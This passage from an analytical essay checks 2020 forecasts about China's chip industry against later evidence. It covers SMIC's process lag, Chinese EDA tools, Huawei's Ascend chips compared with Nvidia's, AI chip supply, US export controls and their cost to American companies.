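The foreign direct product rule also covered SMIC, whose factories relied on American equipment. But Fuller thought that a Chinese foundry might defy the rule and make Huawei's chips if its government asked, so how far SMIC lagged behind TSMC mattered more. In April, Ernst wrote in the South China Morning Post that SMIC was "more than three years behind in leading-edge process technology". In June, he reported the view of industry experts that closing the gap with TSMC would take a decade.

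The two figures are consistent. The April figure measures how far behind SMIC was, since it had just mastered a process that TSMC had mastered more than three years earlier. The June figure of a decade forecasts how long SMIC would need to catch up while TSMC kept advancing. If SMIC was three years behind in 2020 and drew level in 2030, it would have made thirteen years of TSMC's progress in ten. The forecast was therefore fairly hopeful, because it assumed that SMIC would advance about 30 per cent faster than TSMC, the world leader, while SMIC's suppliers were under pressure not to sell to it.

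Later estimates show little sign of such a pace. ITIF put SMIC about five years behind in 2024, and one of its experts described a two-generation lag that had not changed in ten years. American Affairs' *The Evolution of China’s Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls* mentions teardowns (taking chips apart to see how they were made) that put the lag at only three years, but warns that such estimates can mislead. Huawei's products suggest a lag between three and five years, because the company was selling 7-nanometre chips made by TSMC by 2019 and had 7-nanometre chips made by SMIC in 2023.

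Both of Ernst's figures also leave out production volume. A foundry counts as having reached a node once it sells its first chips there, even if it makes few of them and throws many away.

### Fuller's five-year forecast

Fuller made a more specific prediction than Ernst. He wrote in 2020 that Chinese efforts to replace American EDA tools and chip-making equipment with domestic products were "very unlikely to succeed" over the next five years, a period that has now ended.

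An American ban provided a partial test for EDA. In late May 2025 the US government sent letters to the three big vendors. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) cites a filing in which Cadence said that it now needed a licence for EDA transactions with any party in China. Xiaomi had just launched a phone chip, the XRing O1, made on TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. ban on EDA software hits Chinese tech companies hard* predicted that Chinese companies would keep using their existing software but lose the updates and support they needed to keep designing chips for manufacture in Taiwan. The risk-data company Kharon reported that Washington withdrew the restriction within weeks and that Synopsys and Cadence restored access. The ban was too short to show how long a Chinese designer could manage without American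 tools, but it showed that Xiaomi, one of the best, still depended on them five years after Fuller wrote.

Market figures support this, though they are hard to compare. TrendForce's *China's EDA Self-Sufficiency Tops 10% in 2024* (2025) gives almost the same percentage for 2024 that Fuller gave for 2019. Liang and Lin's *China's domestic EDA market share doubled* reports much faster growth, which is consistent with those figures only if they started from a lower figure or measured something else. Worldwide, the three big vendors held over 85 per cent of the market in May 2026, according to Kundojjala, Patel and Wong's *EDA Market Primer* (2026).

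Chinese design tools are weakest at the newest nodes. TrendForce singles out tools for gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate, the part that switches the current, surrounds the channel on every side. The US government put Empyrean on the Entity List in December 2024, which made the company's position harder. Empyrean still aims to join the top tier of EDA vendors, according to TechNode (2025), but TechNode's commentator rejects the idea that China can already do everything itself.

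In October 2025, Reinsch and Junusova reached a similar view in their CSIS paper *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*. They found that the American share of the market was slowly declining, but thought a shortage of skilled workers and poor enforcement of export controls were more pressing threats than Chinese substitutes. The paper's sponsors included Applied Materials and SEMI ESDA, an association of design-software companies. Companies that sell to China benefit from the argument that export controls create competitors, so the paper's modest estimate of that danger deserves some weight.

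Fuller was less accurate about which dependence would hurt Huawei most. He thought that the lack of EDA tools would severely hamper its design work and that manufacturing might recover sooner, with Japanese equipment. But Huawei kept producing new designs, and in 2023 it released the Mate60 smartphone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. Losing its lawful supply of EDA tools had not stopped Huawei from designing an advanced chip. This does not prove that Chinese software had replaced American software, since HiSilicon may have used old tools, domestic ones, or some of the detours that Fuller described.

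The same phone is the best evidence that American officials had underestimated SMIC. The US government had put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020 and, according to CSIS, had tried to keep SMIC and Huawei from going beyond 10 nanometres. CSIS calls the phone's processor a "legitimate breakthrough", though still behind the global state of the art. Fuller had written that Chinese factories could not make Huawei's most advanced chips, which was true in 2020 but not three years later.

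Fuller's forecast about domestic equipment still held, because SMIC reached 7 nanometres with foreign machines. SMIC had no EUV equipment, according to the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis. Older lithography machines can print such fine patterns only if the foundry exposes the same layer several times, and each extra exposure adds cost and another chance of error. McGuire (2025) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that advanced Chinese factories were still getting tools, components and servicing from companies in allied countries. Fuller's prediction that a plant would break down without servicing is therefore still largely untested.

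In 2021 Fuller also expected the controls to stay much the same under President Biden, or even loosen. Instead, in October 2022 the Biden administration restricted advanced chip-making equipment for China as a whole. By Fuller's reasoning, this made substitution more likely, because wider controls give more Chinese and foreign companies a reason to help replace American tools.

Estimates of SMIC's yield, the share of its chips that work, vary widely. SemiAnalysis considered it good for the Mate60 processor. *How Far Behind Is China in the AI Race?* gives 40 per cent, against more than 90 at TSMC, so SMIC would have to start about nine wafers for every four at TSMC to get the same number of working chips. The Taipei Times reported about 20 per cent for Cambricon's best processors. Part of the difference is probably due to chip size. If a single defect ruins a chip and defects fall at random,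 a process that yields 80 per cent for a small phone chip will yield about 33 per cent for a chip five times as large. AI processors are usually much larger than phone processors, so a good yield for phone chips does not imply a similar yield for AI chips.

Low yields also use up scarce capacity. The Council on Foreign Relations finds that the equipment controls limit the quality and quantity of China's advanced chips. However, the research group Epoch AI now considers high-bandwidth memory the main bottleneck in Huawei's AI chip production.

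China's position in lithography has changed least since 2020. Fuller reported in 2021 that machines from SMEE, China's main lithography company, were still at the laboratory stage. He cited an estimate that even a 90-nanometre factory using only Chinese equipment could not be ready before 2026. In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had completed a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen and that the first working chips were expected between 2028 and 2030, near the end of the decade Ernst's report discusses. TSMC was already selling 5-nanometre chips made with ASML's EUV machines in 2020.

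## Whether China can close the gap: Ernst's judgment and the record since

Ernst expected uneven progress. In a sentence from the report quoted by Schneider, he predicts that "islands of technological excellence" will persist alongside "deeply entrenched structural weaknesses" in China's AI chip industry. In June 2020 Ernst added that it "would take years for China to become fully independent" in designing and fabricating leading-edge AI chips. He did not say how many years, or how widespread excellence could become before it no longer counted as "islands". Almost any outcome short of complete success or complete failure would fit the forecast, so it is hard to test without more specific measures.

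His newspaper article of 9 April 2020 seems more optimistic only because of its headline, "China may forge ahead of the US in AI chip race". The South China Morning Post's *Dieter Ernst* page lists it under a bolder headline, in which China "may well beat the US". In the article itself, Ernst writes that China lags considerably in chip design and fabrication, that only about 5 per cent of world production takes place there, and that semiconductors have overtaken crude oil as China's largest import. He uses "forge ahead" to describe what the Chinese leadership wants. Editors usually write the headlines, and here they probably presented that aim as a forecast.

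According to China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, debates about China's self-sufficiency are fruitless unless people first define success. In AI chips, closing the gap could mean matching the world's best chip, making enough chips, or building competitive AI models despite weaker chips. China's results differ widely across these three.

### Huawei's best chip and Nvidia's

Huawei's main AI chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, is much slower than Nvidia's B300. According to Epoch AI, the Ascend 950 can perform 2 quadrillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, a coarse but fast format, while the B300 can perform 13.5 quadrillion. On 8-bit numbers, the Ascend 950 is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI concludes that Huawei is about four years behind.

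The gap had been narrowing until recently. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that Western chips were roughly ten times as fast as Chinese ones in 2018 but only three times as fast in 2025. They compared speeds on 16-bit numbers, so the jump from three times to almost seven exaggerates how much has changed since. But part of the change is real. McGuire notes in *China’s AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei's Ascend 950 has less processing power than the 910C, the chip it replaces. Many of the 910C's dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations) reportedly came from TSMC, which had made them for shell companies acting for Huawei. The 950 depends much more on SMIC. Huawei shrank each die from about 665 square millimetres to about 400, and Epoch AI thinks it did so because large dies are more likely to contain a defect.

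Huawei's chip compares better when price is taken into account. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DT, the version with faster memory, costs about $20,000, half as much as a B300. The B300 would then offer 3.4 times as much calculation per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of its memory, and it often limits inference. However, The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60 per cent. If Epoch AI's assumed price was right before the increase, the 950DT now offers less memory bandwidth per dollar than the B300.

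Huawei has brought forward the launch of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, to early 2027, according to *China's AI superchip set to reshape the 'arms race'* (Thompson, 2026). Huawei says that each generation will double the computing power of the last, which would bring the 960 roughly level with Nvidia's H100. Nvidia will have newer chips by then, and Epoch AI expects its lead per chip to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's next generation. Huawei plans to make up for this by stacking layers of circuits, but the first Ascend chip built that way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's first.

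Huawei is closer to Nvidia in linking chips together. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend chips, compared with 72 chips in Nvidia's standard rack, and a system of 8,192 chips is due at the end of 2026. A Morgan Stanley analyst quoted by The Straits Times thinks this is narrowing the effective gap. But Tom's Hardware puts the CloudMatrix's power consumption at nearly four times that of comparable Nvidia systems. In the larger system, distant chips will have to share connections that may become congested, and Huawei has not published measurements of how much this slows the system down. Huawei's work on linking chips is perhaps the best current example of one of Ernst's islands, because the engineering is good but the company cannot get good enough chips.

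### How many chips China has

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia would make about four times as many chips, and each would perform on average six to seven times as much calculation, so their total computing power would be about 26 times that of Huawei's chips. This amounts to 23 million "H100-equivalents" (the number of H100 chips that would do the same work) for Nvidia and 880,000 for Huawei. McGuire reached a similar result in December 2025 using a different method. He calculated that even if Huawei made 2 million chips in 2026, it would produce only 4 or 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

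Much of Huawei's output also depends on foreign memory. Of the 1.5 million chips, Epoch AI thinks only about 240,000 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, the stacked kind that leading AI chips need. Another 750,000 will use a slower type that Chinese companies can supply. The rest will use smuggled memory or what remains of a foreign stockpile, which Epoch AI expects to run out this year. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

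SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about manufacturing. It calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. This is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate, because a die also needs memory beside it to be a usable AI chip.

Comparing Huawei with Nvidia exaggerates China's shortage, because China also has other suppliers and a large stock of American chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the AI computing power produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China made itself. That is a ratio of about seven to one, rather than 26 to one. Smuggled chips may account for about a third of China's total. Epoch AI's median estimate of the smuggled amount is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a wide range of 290,000 to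 1.6 million. China therefore has a larger supply than its own industry could provide, but that supply is insecure in the way Ernst described.

The largest American data centres also have far more computing capacity than Chinese ones. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

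### Competitive models on weaker chips

China has come closest to closing the gap in AI models. In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released R1, which CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* considers broadly comparable to the best American models of mid-2024. In late 2026 the best Chinese models are still only some months behind the American frontier, while Huawei's chips are years behind Nvidia's. This is partly because DeepSeek gets more out of each chip than was usual. It trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at two dollars an hour. That figure covers only the final training run, not the hundreds of experiments before it. SemiAnalysis, cited by CSIS, put DeepSeek's total spending on servers at $1.63 billion. CSIS also finds strong evidence that DeepSeek trained partly on the outputs of OpenAI's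 models, a technique called distillation that saves a follower some of the cost of the original research.

The chips behind these models were mostly American. Blablová and Rahman found that over 90 per cent of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. In September 2026 The Straits Times reported that leading Chinese laboratories still largely used Nvidia chips for training but used more domestic chips to run the finished models. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, but according to Epoch AI it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers present and went back to Nvidia. However, Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that developers have begun to train some models on Chinese chips.

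Running models for customers takes more computing as the number of users grows. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in a single data centre. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 320,000 of these chips in 2026, so one customer could take half of that year's supply. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Prices and customers' habits presumably explain some of that difference, but a company short of chips cannot serve many more people, however good its model is.

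Ernst's claim that China's AI achievements lack "a robust foundation in leading-edge AI chips" therefore still describes China in 2026 quite well. He was less clear about how much a country could achieve without that foundation, and China has since achieved a great deal without it.

### Controls on finished AI chips

When Ernst wrote, Chinese companies that were not on the US Entity List could still buy Nvidia's best products. The Biden administration ended this on 7 October 2022 by restricting AI chips for China as a whole. The rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of the connections between chips. According to CSIS, Nvidia got round it using the electrical fuses in its chips, which allow the company to switch off defective parts. Nvidia blew some of the fuses in its A100 to slow the chip's connections to below the limit, left the processing power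 unchanged, and sold the result in China as the A800. It later made a similar version of the H100, called the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3.

US officials had expected Chinese customers to fall back on a chip from 2017. Former officials told CSIS that they understood the mistake by December 2022, but the government did not correct the limits until October 2023. In September 2023, SemiAnalysis said it was "abundantly clear" that the controls were failing, but near-equivalents of Nvidia's best chips were still legal in China at the time.

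Nvidia then sold China a much weaker chip, the H20. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for it, which froze orders. In July Nvidia announced that sales could resume. In return, Nvidia was to pay the US government 15 per cent of the revenue, according to The Star's *Huawei bypasses Nvidia AI chips in touting key breakthrough for China* (2025). In December 2025 the administration also approved the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained barred. But the administration also restricted advanced chips for Chinese companies operating outside mainland China, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Demystifying America’s Chips War With China*.

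By then the Chinese government had also become an obstacle. It pressed technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's China-only chips. According to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, it encouraged them after the H200 decision to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary". McGuire thought such refusals were almost certainly a negotiating tactic. Macau Daily Times' *Nvidia’s AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) described the sales as stalled at the end of June.

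Ernst anticipated some of this. In June 2020 he called decoupling "porous and meandering" and expected restrictions to come gradually because American companies with a stake in the Chinese market would fight it. Nvidia's modified chips and Jensen Huang's personal lobbying of President Trump over the H20 fit that description closely. Ernst did not foresee that Beijing would turn down chips that Washington was willing to let Nvidia sell.

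### Whether sanctions pay for Chinese research

The blogger Youshu expected Chinese chip makers to fund their research with revenue from orders that sanctions diverted to them. Revenue has since shifted to them. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* cites a Financial Times report that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, while shipments of Nvidia's H200 are stuck. If Huawei spent a fifth of the increase on research, roughly the usual share for American chip companies, it would add $900 million a year to its research budget.

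CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* comes close to Youshu's view. It argues that the controls set off an all-out, state-backed effort. China had concentrated on manufacturing while it could count on Western technology, but it now puts massive resources into semiconductor research. Chinese researchers publish twice as many papers on chip design and production as American researchers do.

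The CSIS paper on DeepSeek reaches a different conclusion. It responds to the law professor Angela Zhang, who argued that the controls had spurred Chinese innovation in efficient AI models. The paper argues that every leading AI company was already pursuing efficiency, that China might be further ahead without the controls, and that the chips Nvidia did not sell to China went mostly to American customers. Only the second point bears directly on Youshu, who was writing about chip orders.

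According to CSIS, before the 2020 restrictions the Chinese Communist Party had ordered government agencies and many state companies to remove foreign technology within three years. Huawei was ready to supply them with an AI chip made by TSMC. The US government then cut Huawei off from TSMC, and Nvidia got the business. The early sanctions therefore returned some Chinese chip orders to an American supplier when they had already been moving to a domestic one.

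Much of the disagreement comes from treating all the restrictions as one policy. Banning Nvidia's chips creates customers for Huawei, as Youshu expected, but banning chip-making machines and memory limits how many of those customers Huawei can serve. The second effect seems stronger at present, since Huawei cannot meet demand and has raised its prices. McGuire calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output. He wants to keep the controls, but Epoch AI's figures support the same conclusion. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had "never been the problem" but that the ban on advanced chips was.

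Youshu may still be right about the 2030s, because research funded now could produce machines and memory that China lacks. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, China expands its memory production eighteenfold and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be at least 13 times Huawei's output in 2026, but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

### What the restrictions cost American companies

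In his April article, Ernst wrote that technology warfare "may end up hurting the US even more" than China, especially its chip and AI industries. Schneider's review quotes figures showing that China accounted for 67 per cent of Qualcomm's revenue, 57 per cent of Micron's and 49 per cent of Broadcom's. American semiconductor companies spent nearly a fifth of their revenue on research and development, so losing sales in China could also reduce their research spending.

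Suppose a company has revenue of $10 billion, gets $5.7 billion of it from China, the same share as Micron, and loses half of its Chinese sales. Its revenue falls by $2.85 billion. If it keeps spending a fifth of revenue on research, its research budget falls from $2 billion to $1.43 billion. It would have over a quarter less money to develop its next generation of products, and a competitor in Korea or Europe might pick up the lost customers.

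But shares like these probably overstate what the companies stood to lose in 2020, because the restrictions then applied to Huawei and other listed organisations, not to every buyer in China. Companies also differ in whether they count sales by billing location, shipping location or where the product is finally used. A chip shipped to a Chinese factory may leave China inside a phone for an American or European buyer. According to CSIS, Singapore was the billing location for 18 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in one year but the shipping location for only 2 per cent. Such figures can also understate China's share, when goods billed elsewhere end up there.

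Nvidia is the best test, because the controls on AI chips hit it hardest. According to McGuire, China accounted for 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue before the controls. Its sales to China still exceeded $9 billion in the year to October 2023 and reached $17 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025. Fortune (2025) then reports Nvidia's warning that its revenue forecast for the July quarter would have been $8 billion higher without the H20 restrictions. Yet Nvidia kept growing. McGuire cites Huang's statement that it would make four to five million AI chips in 2025, twice as many as in 2024, and Epoch AI expects 5.9 million in 2026.

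The mechanism in the example above did not hold for Nvidia because demand for its chips exceeded supply. Buyers outside China would take whatever TSMC could make for it, except the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market before that market closed. Ernst could hardly have predicted the AI boom, and without it the loss of a fifth of revenue would have been serious. Companies without such excess demand fared worse. The CSIS paper on the limits of export controls finds that makers of chips and chip-making equipment in the United States and allied countries lost substantial revenue, though it gives no total.

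Ernst's claim that the US might suffer more than China has little support so far. His claim that American suppliers were losing their "privileged status as trustworthy suppliers" has more. Morgan Stanley estimates that China's market for AI computing could reach 646 billion yuan by 2030, and American companies may be shut out of much of it even if Washington lifts every restriction.

### Ernst's advice and the security case

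Ernst wanted the US and Chinese governments to give up the idea that one country can advance in AI only at the other's expense. He advised Washington to return to supporting the rule of law in international trade. He thought Beijing should protect foreign companies from forced technology transfer, which he linked to compulsory licensing, cybersecurity certification and restrictive government procurement. He also advised China's leaders to end the rivalries between their agencies, bring universities and industry closer together, and combine innovation, industrial and trade policy in a single strategy.

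These recommendations conflict. If China followed the last set, it would become a stronger competitor, and officials in Washington who already distrust it would have more reason to restrict it. Ernst relies on the gains from shared research to outweigh their fears.

The security case for the controls starts from military use, which Ernst's two articles barely discuss. When the US government introduced the 2022 controls, it argued that China was using supercomputers to improve military decisions, planning and logistics, as well as autonomous military systems. CNAS (2023) adds surveillance to the list. By December 2024 the aim had widened. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* notes that the Commerce Department now openly sought to "impair" China's advanced chip production, and treated the campaign for self-reliance as itself speeding up military modernisation. On that view, the lost sales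 that worried Ernst are worth accepting, and cooperation in AI research could strengthen an adversary.

Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, applies this reasoning to the recent relaxation of controls. He argues that China's restrictions on rare earth exports frightened the Trump administration into a truce, and that the administration may be giving up a long-term technological advantage for short-term stability. CSET found that nearly all of the Chinese military's public orders for AI chips were for American designs, which supports his concern. But a military programme that needs a few thousand chips could probably get them from smugglers, who have moved hundreds of thousands. The controls do more to limit the size of China's largest data centres, so the security case for them is strongest if military advantage comes to depend on AI systems that only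 very large data centres can train or run.
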